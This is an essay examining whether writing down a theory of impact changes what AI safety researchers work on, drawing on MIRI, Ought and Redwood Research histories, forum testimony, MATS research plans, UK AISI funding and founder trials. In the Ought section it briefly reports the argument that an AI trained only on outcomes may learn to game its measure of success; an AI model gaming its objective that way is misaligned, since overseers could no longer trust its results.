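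MIRI had a fairly explicit theory of impact. It would clear up basic confusions about ideas such as "optimization" and pass the understanding on to whoever was going to build AGI before they built it. Soares called this "deconfusion", meaning that people become able to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The theory plainly depended on the timing. Soares wrote that "haste is essential" and that MIRI was quite uncertain how long it had, but thought it "very possible" to finish in time.

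Outsiders would have struggled to check whether the programme was on schedule. Soares conceded that the case for progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. He said MIRI had ideas about which short-term feats would indicate progress but didn't name them, and the institute kept the technical work private. MIRI was confident about the programme's prospects: "none of us expect this research to die soon". In its 2019 fundraiser, it still recommended the 2018 update as an overview of where it stood.

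A year later the programme was no longer MIRI's main focus. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. Soares didn't know whether the team had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI shifted its focus partly because the work was going too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive, and Soares thought it better in that situation to give up and try something else.

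So the assumption that MIRI published in 2018 is the one that failed in 2020. This is the closest match among the six cases between a written theory of impact and the reason for a change. It suggests that MIRI's leaders judged the research by the goal they had announced, but it's weaker evidence that announcing the goal in writing made any difference. According to the 2018 update, MIRI had been trying for many years to resolve these confusions before the technology became dangerous, so its leaders could have noticed that they were going to miss that deadline without referring to the update.

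The 2018 update was also meant to persuade software engineers to apply to MIRI, and an author trying to attract recruits has little reason to spell out what would make the project a failure.

The pandemic is a serious rival explanation. In March 2020 MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas, where many researchers lived and worked together in quarantine groups. MIRI reported that this brought shorter feedback cycles, more effort on experiments that could settle important disagreements, and "more resulting pivots". It said the biggest of these pivots was the move away from the 2017 programme. If that is right, conversation and faster experiments largely caused the move. Money seems a less likely cause, since MIRI had received about $6.4 million in support that year.

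MIRI did not abandon the programme completely. Some staff left, some explored other ideas, and some tried to rescue the original research. Soares still had some hope for the theory behind it.

### MIRI turns to policy

After 2020 MIRI had no agreed replacement plan. It spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and publishing its reasons for thinking the situation was dire. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he could see no way out "through hard work alone". In 2023 MIRI decided to put policy and communications ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the decision in January 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

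MIRI now had even less hope that anybody would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It also had more hope in public opinion. Until recently, MIRI had placed much more hope in alignment research than in an international agreement, despite the lack of progress in alignment, because the obstacles to an agreement seemed so obvious. But Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-visited page for a week, and many non-specialists reacted more sensibly than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum later that year, the majority leader opened by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

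Yudkowsky's *TIME* article probably did help to change MIRI's choice, but it wasn't a theory of impact for a research project, and it seems to have mattered because of how readers responded. MIRI had assumed that the public would not take such arguments seriously, and publishing them turned out to test that assumption. MIRI would have learned much less if Yudkowsky had written the article but not published it.

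The article was only one of several influences. Leading AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had begun to warn publicly about the dangers of AI, and ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation. MIRI had also changed its chief executive. Any of these might have been enough to prompt a new strategy.

One MIRI staff member drew a different conclusion from the same facts, arguing in the update that the institute would contribute more in the medium to long term through research than through public communications. This person wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and to aim technical arguments at regulators and AI companies. MIRI didn't stop research altogether. It said in its end-of-year update that it still supported some alignment work, but that the field had moved far too slowly to prevent disaster (MIRI, 2024).

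Bourgon also describes a much older reversal at MIRI. Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, a plan that relied on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky first looked into the alignment problem, he concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on alignment instead. Bourgon credits the change to studying the problem. That study may well have involved a lot of writing, but an account from two decades later can't show what the writing contributed.

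### Ought keeps its idea and changes the project

Ought was a nonprofit that worked on "factored cognition", the idea of breaking a hard question into small pieces and having people answer the pieces without ever seeing the whole. If this worked, people might be able to check an AI's reasoning on questions that none of them could judge alone. Ought kept working on the idea for years while changing almost everything else.

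Ought's first documented change was to pause a side project called Predicting Slow Judgments in 2018. The project tried to predict what people would conclude after thinking for a long time, mostly from what they said after thinking briefly. Participants judged political statements and rough numerical estimates. The data had problems, and two researchers who tried to make the predictions by hand found the task very hard and did about as well as a simple statistical model. One of Ought's founders had spent about 400 hours on the project. Ought planned to keep it on hold until it could use data from its factored cognition experiments, because lessons from politics and estimation might not carry over to the setting it cared about (*Progress Update*, 2018).

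This is the right kind of reason, because it concerns a step between the research and its purpose. But Ought gave it after the disappointing results, and said only that contributing to factored cognition had "always" been a key goal. The results might have been enough to stop the project even if nobody had considered transfer.

A team member had also surveyed the others about what went wrong. Ought concluded that in its next academic collaboration it should explain the project's goals more fully to newcomers and decide every month whether to continue, change course or cancel. Notes from those monthly reviews, if anyone kept them, would be better evidence on the value of writing than any of Ought's public posts.

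Ought's main programme changed in stages. *Progress update October 2019* (Ought, 2019) reports that it had switched from breaking down tasks to breaking down the evaluation of an expert's work. More than 60 participants were together contributing over 150 hours a week. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes the last of these experiments.

In that experiment, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely to be true or very likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, or with smaller claims that each had their own quotations. A second expert chose quotations to undermine the argument. Judges then saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the claim counted as false.

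The results were mildly encouraging. Judges who saw only the claim could not tell the true ones from the false ones. With one layer of evidence, the method classified 65% of the 49 claims correctly, and with two layers, 69%. But Ought picked the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. Under two other rules, accuracy was 59% and 55%, not much better than guessing, and Ought called the method "brittle".

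The important question for Ought's larger programme was whether deeper arguments would work better than shallow ones. A two-layer argument can cover a film review, but Ought eventually wanted to evaluate claims about entire collections of books. Its results did not show whether two layers were significantly better than one. Ought wrote that it would like to show that accuracy improves with depth, suggested several fixes for the judges' mistakes, and looked forward to five-layer arguments.

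Ought wrapped up the experiments at the end of 2019 and had built Elicit, a tool for making forecasts, by October 2020 (Ought, 2020). Anyone who read this plan in January 2020 would have expected bigger experiments of the same type, so it was a poor guide even to the next few months.

Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) argued that nearly all decisions depend on forecasts and that nobody had a convincing way to train AI to answer hard qualitative questions. Training a system to imitate people would probably not take it far beyond human ability, and doing better would probably require "yet unproven approaches such as factored cognition". So the new project still depended on factored cognition, and Ought saw forecasting partly as a way to test it. This is a good reason to work on forecasting, but it doesn't explain why the earlier experiments ended when they did.

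Other things had changed by then. GPT-3 had shown what a model could learn by imitating a huge amount of text. The pandemic had made many statistical forecasts useless, and Ought used this to argue for human judgement. Ought also raised $3.8 million in donations between the report on the film reviews and the announcement about forecasting.

Ought changed direction again within about a year. In an August 2022 question-and-answer session, Ought explained that while building Ergo, a programming library for forecasters, its staff realised that people often struggled more with the research and reasoning behind a good forecast than with a lack of forecasting tools. In 2021 they therefore turned Elicit into a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. The staff discovered the problem by building a tool, although someone with a clear list of the steps between a forecasting tool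 and a better forecast might have suspected it sooner.

Ought published its fullest theory of change in 2022, arguing that AI systems should work through steps that people can understand and supervise, because a system trained only on final results may learn to game the measure of success. Elicit, Ought's research assistant, was supposed to show that this safer design could also be useful. By then Ought had been building Elicit for a year, and about 1,500 people were using it every month. The document therefore can't be the reason the project began, though it may have affected later work.

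When somebody asked why Ought didn't work on alignment directly, its staff gave several reasons for building a product. One was that their approach needed users who cared about good reasoning. They also admitted that "as a team we just like building things". Planning to release a product also helped them choose what to study. In the early experiments, choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right method. I find it easy to believe that these practical reasons mattered more than anything in the theory of change.

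Ought's *Elicit*, a longer version of the 2022 plan, gave details "even where we know it will change". Ought expected Elicit to grow from literature reviews into a general-purpose reasoning assistant. In response to a worry that the tool might speed up dangerous AI research, Ought said it would focus on supporting safety research, especially conceptual work. Elicit now focuses on the life sciences, according to Foresight Institute's *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, a profile of its chief executive. There may be good reasons for the change, but writing down the earlier intention evidently did not keep the project to it.

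### Redwood starts and stops interpretability research

Redwood Research, another nonprofit, took up mechanistic interpretability in late 2021 and had largely lost faith in it a year later. Two of its researchers, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, give the fullest account of why in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which Redwood posted in January 2026. They were recalling events from three or four years earlier, so their memories may be inaccurate.

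Buck Shlegeris recalls that Redwood started the work partly because the field looked promising, Anthropic had shared unpublished results, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought it was a reasonable idea. Shlegeris also believed the work would suit someone good at inventing mathematical concepts, and now regrets giving this so much weight. Redwood also thought at the time that its previous project, on making a classifier harder to fool, had gone pretty well, but Shlegeris now thinks it went surprisingly badly.

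In 2021, Shlegeris at Redwood was giving talks on what the plan for aligning AI would be if people had to carry it out immediately, and on how to improve that plan at the margin. But Shlegeris did not think to choose research projects on that basis. A theory of impact can apparently be clear enough to present to an audience without affecting what the speaker works on.

The doubts grew in late 2022. Redwood had developed causal scrubbing, a method for scoring explanations of a network's behaviour. When the researchers applied it to existing explanations, the scores were unimpressive, which "kind of shook us a little". Meanwhile Ryan Greenblatt was trying to work out how very small language models choose between "is" and "was". The models used a huge number of overlapping rules of thumb, and Greenblatt found no simple way to write them down. Most of that work was never made public.

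In December Shlegeris spent part of a holiday week alone, asking himself whether mechanistic interpretability really made sense. Greenblatt remembers that they were already much more pessimistic by then. They also went through possible uses of the research one at a time, and very often found an easier route that didn't involve the kind of explanation they had been producing. Advocates of a written theory of impact recommend something similar, but neither Shlegeris nor Greenblatt mentions writing anything down. In early 2023 they began comparing their methods with simple alternatives and looking for problems where access to a model's internals would give them a clear advantage.

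*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* includes a guess that Redwood stopped because other methods would serve its goals better, and Greenblatt's account largely supports this. Redwood's researchers published their own doubts in December 2023, in a written dialogue with Neel Nanda and others (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*). One opening statement was that current work fails to explain much of how well models perform. Redwood had changed its mind about a year earlier, so the dialogue could have influenced readers' choices but not Redwood's original decision.

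Lost funding may also have contributed to the change. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Redwood never received a $6.6 million grant that FTX's charitable fund had awarded it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt attribute the change to their research results and their reasoning about the uses of that research, but the loss came at almost the same time.

Shlegeris thinks Redwood's interpretability team should have worried less about reasoning backwards from a goal and behaved more like biologists with the first microscope, who look at things and report whatever is interesting. But he also thinks Redwood should not have done interpretability at all, and would have realised this if it had thought harder about how AI would develop and what the safety plan should be. These views are compatible if a theory of impact is more useful for choosing a field than for choosing each experiment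 within it. Greenblatt worries that Redwood has since overcorrected towards projects that seem doable, and blames some of the confusion about interpretability on too little public discussion of theories of change.

### Whether a document made the difference

No one in these six cases credits the change to a particular sentence, diagram or estimate in a planning document. Redwood's poor scores come closest, but those were measurements. MIRI published an estimate with its change of strategy, from a poll in which most of its researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI, but Bourgon uses the figure to explain what MIRI means by "soon", not the decision itself.

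Clear cases of a written assumption failing while the work went on are also hard to find. MIRI's 2017 programme comes closest, because the institute kept supporting it on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022 after its leaders had concluded that progress was too slow. That may have been reasonable, since slow progress is a good reason to stop making something the main focus but may still leave a case for a few people to see whether they can fix it. Ought carried factored cognition into new projects after weak results, but those results came from small experiments and did not refute the idea, which Ought openly called unproven.

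Several of the changes seem to have depended on people thinking about impact. MIRI compared its progress with a deadline, Ought asked what its users lacked, and Redwood asked what its explanations were for. Disappointing results or practical experience also contributed in each case. The records don't show any change that happened because somebody tried to write down their theory of impact and couldn't.

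### How far published cases can support a general claim

Three organisations that chose to explain themselves are not a representative sample of alignment research. They relied on donors and wanted to hire, so they had reasons to publish, which an independent researcher might not have. The sample also omits ideas that people dropped in private.

Even a fair sample of six would be weak evidence of how often writing matters. If writing was decisive in 30% of all changes of direction, six changes picked at random would include no such case about one time in eight (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). These six are also not independent. Shlegeris had worked on MIRI's abandoned programme before Redwood, MIRI helped set up an office space that Redwood used, and Open Philanthropy funded all three organisations. If the six count as three separate cases, the chance of seeing none rises to about one in three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

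The published reasons may also be too flattering. Shlegeris says that Redwood felt pressure to "project strength" while competing with Anthropic for staff, and that it first presented its classifier results as more successful than they were. It corrected this after criticism. Organisations under similar pressure might present their decisions as carefully planned. None of these three credits a planning document, even though doing so would have made it look good. This is weak evidence that such documents didn't drive the decisions, but the organisations may have thought the writing too ordinary to mention.

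The cases can rule out some strong claims. A team can write a detailed theory of impact without setting a public test for it, as MIRI did in its 2018 update. Teams can also make large and apparently sensible changes without crediting any document. To find out whether private writing helped, someone would need the drafts, meeting notes and abandoned proposals from before each decision.

The table gives the answers for the six changes. Each date is when the organisation changed course, as far as the documents show, not when it published its reasons.

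| Change | Written beforehand | When | Main reason given | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought pauses Predicting Slow Judgments | Unclear; the goal appears in the update announcing the pause | 2018 | Little gained, and the lessons might not transfer | Problems with the data |
| Ought moves from human experiments to forecasting | Hopes for larger experiments, published as the old ones ended | 2020 | Forecasting is valuable and a proving ground for the old idea | GPT-3, the pandemic, new donations |
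| MIRI drops its 2017 programme as its main focus | A theory of impact with a deadline but no public test | 2020 | Progress too slow | Move out of Berkeley, faster feedback |
| Ought moves from forecasting to a research assistant | A plan to automate forecasting | 2021 | Users lacked good research more than forecasting tools | The team liked building products |
| Redwood turns away from its early interpretability work | Talks on alignment plans, which did not guide the choice of project | Late 2022 to early 2023 | Poor explanations, and easier routes to most uses | Loss of the FTX grant |
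| MIRI puts policy ahead of research | Essays on how dire the situation was | 2023 | Less hope in research, more in public opinion | GPT-4, a new chief executive |

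## Researchers' testimony and programmes that require a written theory of impact

Published histories leave out most private notes and planning meetings. Other evidence about the effects of such notes and meetings comes from people who have written a theory of impact, and from programmes that require everybody to write one.

In July 2020 the researcher Michael Aird asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can, whether research organisations make theory of change diagrams and whether they should (*Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams?*, MichaelA, 2020). Aird used the term for flowcharts that link an organisation's planned actions to the outcomes it cares about. The question covered research of every kind, and eleven people answered.

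Such diagrams seemed to be rare. Aird at first knew of only two from research organisations, and had helped make one of them at Convergence Analysis, a former employer. By December the count had reached six, including something like a diagram from MIRI in 2017, the year it began a research programme that it later gave up.

Aird thought that drawing a diagram might show an organisation that research its staff find fascinating has no clear path to the outcomes it wants, but this was a hypothetical example. The benefit Aird reported from Convergence was that the diagram had helped the staff think of ways to measure their progress.

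### Answers for and against

Michael Plant, who ran the Happier Lives Institute, gave the most favourable account. The institute studies subjective well-being, or how people rate their own lives. Plant found it "quite a painful process" to state the institute's assumptions and talk them through, but believed that the team would otherwise have made a less thoughtful plan and that each member would have had a separate plan in mind. Afterwards the staff asked the people they hoped to influence what worried them about measures of well-being and what new information would make them more likely to use them. The institute based its research agenda on the replies.

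This example shows nearly every step from writing down a theory to changing a choice. The staff wrote down who had to act differently, noticed that they didn't know what those people needed, and asked them. Plant doesn't say what the agenda would have been otherwise. The account names no project that was dropped or redirected, and a team that surveyed its audience without drawing anything might have ended up with the same questions.

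Lukas Gloor, who had worked at a small research organisation in a young field, was sceptical of written theories of change. When asked for one, Gloor's reaction was "Who is this for?", because it felt tedious to write down what colleagues already knew in a form too simple to be useful. Gloor thought such an organisation should hire people who are good at setting priorities, and that those people think about paths to impact every day.

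Gloor preferred a leaner kind of strategy discussion. One person writes up what could be improved, and the core staff use this to find the less obvious questions that matter most. They discuss those questions until they agree on what to do, and somebody records the result. So the sceptic's alternative also involves writing. Gloor mainly objected to starting from the organisation's mission and spelling out every step when most steps are not in dispute.

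Gloor also described what may be the discussion's best example of a document that preceded a change. While at the Effective Altruism Foundation, Gloor wrote a private analysis of things the foundation could try to accumulate, such as money, influence, and contacts with computer science expertise. Gloor estimated how useful each would be depending on which interventions turned out to matter most. The analysis helped Gloor clarify objections to the foundation's direction in 2015 and 2016. It led to few important changes right away, but in 2017 the foundation made major changes that "strongly reflected" its conclusions.

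Gloor had little reason to exaggerate, having just argued against this sort of paperwork. Still, Gloor was recalling events from several years earlier, and already had the objections that the analysis helped to clarify. Other people may have reached the same conclusions by other routes. The delay also makes such effects hard to measure, since an evaluator who checked after six months would probably have recorded that the document changed nothing. Gloor never published the document, partly because outsiders might have thought the foundation was treating people as instruments.

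Max Daniel thought that nearly all organisations should plan explicitly and usually publish their plans, but he largely agreed with the saying that "plans are useless, planning is everything". On this view, the benefit comes from leaders thinking harder, and publication helps mostly by making them take more care and less through outsiders' comments. This is nearly the opposite of Dewar's experience with the manufacturing company, which had plans but needed an outsider to read them.

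Daniel and Gloor disagreed less than this suggests, because they had different decisions in mind. Daniel accepted that a written plan adds little once somebody has noticed that a decision is important, but was concerned about decisions that nobody notices. Daniel had seen managers who wanted to evaluate a programme some years after it began but had never recorded how its participants were doing at the start. A planning checklist would probably have prevented that. But avoiding this mistake in running the programme would not have shown the managers whether to run a different one.

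Aird suggested to Gloor that diagrams might become more useful as an organisation grows, since it gets harder to keep everyone in agreement and to hire only people who are good at setting priorities. Gloor agreed, but worried that documents would only partly make up for the loss of a small organisation's culture. This seems plausible, though small teams can also disagree without knowing it. In 2021 the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a forecasting group, consisted of Nuño Sempere and Ozzie Gooen. Sempere drew diagrams of how forecasting might do good, and Gooen found the process useful for getting the two of them "on the same page". Sempere also invited comments and wrote that they might change what QURI focused on the following year.

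Writing down a theory can also make a choice worse. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Aird quotes in the same discussion, pointed out that people's best attempt to put an idea into words may be "dumber" than their real sense of it. A researcher with good reasons for a project that are hard to articulate could write them down badly, find the result unconvincing, and drop the project. An observer would see that the researcher's choice had changed and perhaps count it as a success for the method.

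A commenter called ddavies, writing mostly about organisations outside effective altruism, noted that people who have spent years acquiring a skill can't easily move to a more useful project. If they discovered that their work had no path to impact and said so, they could lose funding or standing with colleagues, so some avoid finding out. If that is common, voluntary exercises will tend to attract people whose projects are already easy to defend, and the projects that most need scrutiny won't get it.

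While working with one of the ten largest American foundations, Matt Lerner saw what can go wrong when this kind of exercise is compulsory. Staff there expressed everything as a diagram, filling pages with tiny boxes and arrows, and Lerner got the impression that they made diagrams even where these made no sense, because the order had come from above. Lerner still favoured diagrams but suggested a limit of about twenty boxes. Aird took from this that such documents may work better when the people writing them believe in them. A commenter called ishaan wrote that a nice diagram that doesn't inform any decision "hasn't really done anything".

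### The MATS research plan

MATS, a training programme that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced researchers, is a good place to apply that test because it requires all its scholars to write a theory of change. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes a cohort of 63 scholars. Most of them spent ten weeks in Berkeley, from January to March 2024, each working on a project under a mentor.

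Halfway through, every scholar had to submit a research plan with three parts: a threat model (an account of how AI might cause serious harm), a theory of change for addressing that threat, and a project with specific activities and deadlines. MATS ran a workshop and office hours on the plan, and Aird led a separate workshop on theories of change. Ten former scholars graded the plans. The median score was 76 out of 100 overall and 32 out of 40 for the theory of change.

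By the halfway point, scholars had made most of their choices. They had applied to specific mentors with particular research agendas. Mentors usually helped shape the project, and some assigned a topic or offered a list. The ten scholars who worked with Neel Nanda had gone through a trial period before Christmas, and the pairs Nanda accepted continued the projects they had begun then. A plan written in February could still change what scholars did in the second half of the programme or in the four-month extension, but it came too late to influence their original choice.

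MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the instructions for the following summer's cohort, explicitly puts the choice of project before its justification. Scholars had to describe their project and give "a justification of why you chose this project in consultation with your mentor". MATS expected the plan to take five to eight hours and wanted it to serve as "a focus for critically evaluating your research project". But MATS also modelled the plan on an application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a major funder of AI safety research, and wanted scholars to learn to explain their work "persuasively and tactfully".

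These two aims conflict. Someone evaluating a project critically should be willing to conclude that it isn't worth doing, while a grant applicant has to argue that it is. The scoring reduced the conflict a little. Graders looked for key assumptions, uncertainties and ways the project might fail, so a scholar could gain marks by admitting weaknesses. They also looked for a plan to deal with those failures, and for how the timeline might change if the work went badly. But they gave no marks for comparing the project with an alternative or for stating what result would make the scholar stop, so a scholar could get full marks for a careful account of a project that they should have abandoned.

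The grades also informed decisions about who could join the extension. Rocket and colleagues write in one place that this happened "occasionally", and in another they list grades as one of three criteria, with mentors' endorsements and independent funding. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 scholars who applied. The extension was meant for continuing existing projects, so a scholar who used the plan to express serious doubts was taking a risk, even if a small one.

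It isn't clear whether the scholars got feedback on their plans in time to use it. In 2024 MATS told them to expect it by the end of the summer programme, which would be too late for that summer's project. Before then, they could show drafts to their mentors, peers and the programme's research managers. If a scholar changed direction because of such a conversation, the plan may have prompted the conversation, but the other person's response also contributed to the change.

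The research managers met regularly with scholars throughout the winter programme anyway. One scholar said a manager had encouraged them to think about theory of change and the motivation for their research direction, and another valued having "a space to question what I was working on". Neither comment mentions the written plan. A mentor, asked whether research management had improved meetings with scholars, was unsure but guessed that without it "we probably would have settled on the same direction", only more slowly. That remark concerns conversations, but a similar comparison with what would have happened otherwise would be useful to anyone studying the research plan.

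### What the winter figures measure

Scholars rated themselves out of ten on four abilities at the start and end of the winter programme. Their average rating for theory of change rose by 1.25 points, the smallest of the four increases. Research taste rose by 1.35, technical skill by 1.53 and knowledge of the field by 1.93.

The theory-of-change question combined several things, including how well scholars understood the risks from AI and whether that understanding informed their current direction. A scholar could therefore move from five to seven either by changing projects after coming to understand the risks better or by learning to justify the same project, and the ratings don't show which happened. They also don't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of spending ten weeks among researchers, with seminars and weekly discussions of AI strategy.

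The clearest improvement was in applying for money. At the start, 69% of scholars felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident or very confident. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 30 of the 42 scholars who applied for support for their extension. Many had reused parts of their research plans in their applications. Rocket and colleagues credit the redesigned plan and the workshops with reducing scholars' difficulties with grant writing, which seems reasonable given that they designed the plan for this purpose.

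The 71% success rate is harder to interpret because it has no comparison group of similar scholars who had not written a plan. MATS had accepted only 15% of its applicants, so its scholars might have done well with the fund even without writing one.

If, however, a scholar would have failed to get a grant without the plan and taken a job outside AI safety, then writing the plan did affect what the scholar worked on. The scholar used it to persuade a funder to pay for an existing project, and may have learned nothing about the project from writing it. Advocates of theories of impact might still welcome this effect if the project was good, but a plan can also help a bad project get funded.

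Scholars may also have changed projects less in the winter programme than in the previous summer's. The number who saw their publication record as an obstacle to their career rose during the summer programme but fell during the winter one. Rocket and colleagues suggest that the winter scholars had concentrated on a publishable project "instead of pivoting repeatedly or working on unpublishable work", and say that this fits their own impressions.

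This evidence is thin because it comes from a question about career obstacles, asked of two cohorts with different scholars and mentors, and the authors do not credit the research plan with the difference. But if the plan did affect pivoting, it could have reduced it, because scholars who have set out activities and deadlines have a reason to stick to them. That might be good for someone who has ten weeks to finish a paper. It would also mean that counting pivots is a poor way to judge such a programme without also judging whether each pivot was wise.

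Two other questions in MATS's surveys came close to measuring whether scholars' choices changed. MATS asked scholars what they would have done that winter if it had not existed, and 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor. It also asked them to rate seminars on a scale where one meant the seminar was not worth attending and ten meant it "significantly updated your research interests or priorities". The average was 6.8, which is hard to interpret because the two ends of the scale describe different things. Neither question was about the research plan. One extra question, asking what each scholar would be working on if they had never had to write a plan, would have been more informative than the grades.

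### Later MATS cohorts

MATS kept the requirement as it grew. In summer 2025 it had 98 scholars, and it invited ten teams to give talks based on the plans they had written in the middle of the programme (MATS, 2025). *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that MATS has supported 446 people, who have co-authored more than 150 papers, and that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. These are good signs for a training programme, but they don't show whether anyone changed a project because of a research plan.

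There has been one attempt to test how informative the grades are, MATS's unsigned analysis *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (SRP and FRP are names for the research plan). It compares each scholar's grade with ratings from mentors and with whether the scholar later published, apparently using the programme's internal data on the seventh to ninth cohorts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the grade and the other measure put scholars in the same order, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

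| Cohort | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Correlation with having published |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Eighth | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Ninth | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The link with mentors' ratings is weak and the link with publication is about zero. The apparent decline from 0.23 to 0.06 may well be due to chance, since each figure is based on fewer than a hundred scholars. The ninth cohort had also had little time to publish by May 2026, the date of the wider analysis that includes these figures (MATS, 2026).

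Writing the plans could have helped every scholar even if the grades were a bad guide to who did well. Perhaps the graders rewarded a convincing route to reducing risk while the mentors rewarded skilful experiments, a possibility that MATS also raises. The analysis recommends keeping the plan as a "forcing function" that makes scholars do thinking they might otherwise put off. That may be right, but the correlations don't test it, because a scholar who abandoned a bad idea while writing could hand in as good a plan as one who had a good idea from the start.

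MATS's 2025 alumni survey doesn't show whether the programme changed what people worked on. It received 123 responses, probably weighted towards people whose careers had gone well. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 alumni chose research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, and 24 professional connections. None of the reported categories covers a change in what they worked on, but respondents seem to have chosen from a fixed list. If so, alumni who had changed projects could report it only as "other", which six people chose.

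By 2026 MATS was also using the phrase "theory of change" for a different exercise, in which applicants ranked various risks from AI and were scored on how closely their ranking matched a reference ranking. Of the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants, 3.8% made at least one research team's list of preferred candidates, compared with 15.1% of the highest-scoring fifth (MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*). MATS considers the question an effective screen that takes few resources.

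A ranking of risks doesn't show how a project would lead to an outcome. The score measures how closely an applicant agrees with whoever made the reference ranking, and an applicant can also score well by guessing what MATS wants. Selecting applicants by this score changes who gets to do research. It could even reduce the effect of written research plans if it screens out the people who would have questioned the assumptions that everyone else shares.

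MATS could measure the effect of the plans fairly easily. It already has scholars' applications, plans and final presentations, so it could check how many projects changed and when. To learn whether the plans caused the changes, it could randomly assign half the scholars to write their plans in the first week and the rest in the fifth, then compare the two groups' projects just before the second group starts writing. One cohort might be too small to reveal a modest effect, but MATS runs a new one about twice a year.

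### The Alignment Project and x-risk sheets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for a theory of change earlier, before it agrees to fund the work. Its Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that started in July 2025, received more than 800 applications in its first round and shortlisted 101. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the shortlisted applicants then worked with the institute's team "to sharpen their theory of change, execution plan and budgets". Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

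Applicants at this stage can still redesign a project easily, and they have someone knowledgeable to talk to. If writing a theory of impact ever changes research, it should do so here. UK AISI doesn't report whether any of the 101 proposals changed in substance, but it presumably has both the first applications and the full proposals and could compare them. A change in the research question or method would be more interesting than a better explanation of the original one.

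Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of writing from the effect of the advice, or of an applicant's wish to please a funder. Some applicants also already have a method when they apply. One funded project will test a way of training AI systems that Eva Silverstein, one of its leaders, had developed with a colleague. It aims to find out whether the method makes the results of training easier to predict and steer. In a case like this, a theory of change probably explains how an existing idea could help with alignment, though it might still influence which experiments the researchers run first.

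In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a much lighter requirement in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Researchers would attach an "x-risk sheet" to a paper, explaining how the work relates to existential risks from AI (human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects). MATS included the proposal in the reading list for its 2024 research plan.

Counting the papers that carry such a sheet would show how far the practice has spread, but not whether it changes research. Authors attach the sheet to a finished paper, when it is too late to choose a different project. The sheet could still affect their choice of project if they know from the start that they will have to fill one in, or if struggling to complete one makes them choose their next project more carefully. To detect either effect, a study would have to follow the same authors across papers and compare them with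 authors who never filled in a sheet.

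## Randomised trials in which founders were taught to write down a theory

Management researchers have run several randomised trials with company founders, but none seem to exist for alignment researchers. In *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) pooled four of these trials, covering 759 firms. The four trials took place in Milan (2016 and 2017), Turin (2018) and London (2019).

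### What the two groups learned

Founders applied for a free management course. Most had a very young company or only an idea for one, though the London trial also admitted more established small firms. The researchers randomly assigned them to a treated group or a control group, and both groups attended the same number of sessions on the same topics. Everyone learned to fill in a business model canvas, a chart with nine boxes for things such as customers, costs and sources of revenue. They also learned to gather evidence through interviews, surveys and A/B tests, in which different customers see different versions of something.

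Only the treated founders had to explain why the contents of the boxes, taken together, would create value for customers. They then derived hypotheses from that explanation and tested them. Control founders could use the same techniques on whatever they liked. The instructor suggested a larger survey to any founder who planned to survey too few customers, but told only treated founders whether their survey would test the beliefs they had stated.

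One treated founder in London wanted to sell consumer electronics in a customer-friendly way. His theory was that customers know little about technology and only care about solving a specific problem. If so, he should hide technical details and advertise solutions instead of products. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and others as products. The first kind sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business, at 5,000 a month. His theory led to the experiment, and the experiment seems to have affected what he sold. He might have tried something similar without the course, though, because he already wanted to make buying electronics easier when he joined.

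*Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes* (Coali, Gambardella and Novelli, 2024) illustrates the method with an imaginary founder planning a digital service for laundries in Milan. The founder thinks customers are unhappy because laundries close before customers finish work. Before running a survey, the founder writes down a prediction, for example that at least half of families with two professional careers would like longer hours. The survey might support this but show that few families would collect their washing from a central pick-up point. The founder could then keep the longer hours and deliver to people's homes. Choosing the figure beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result, which is also the purpose of Dewar's signposts.

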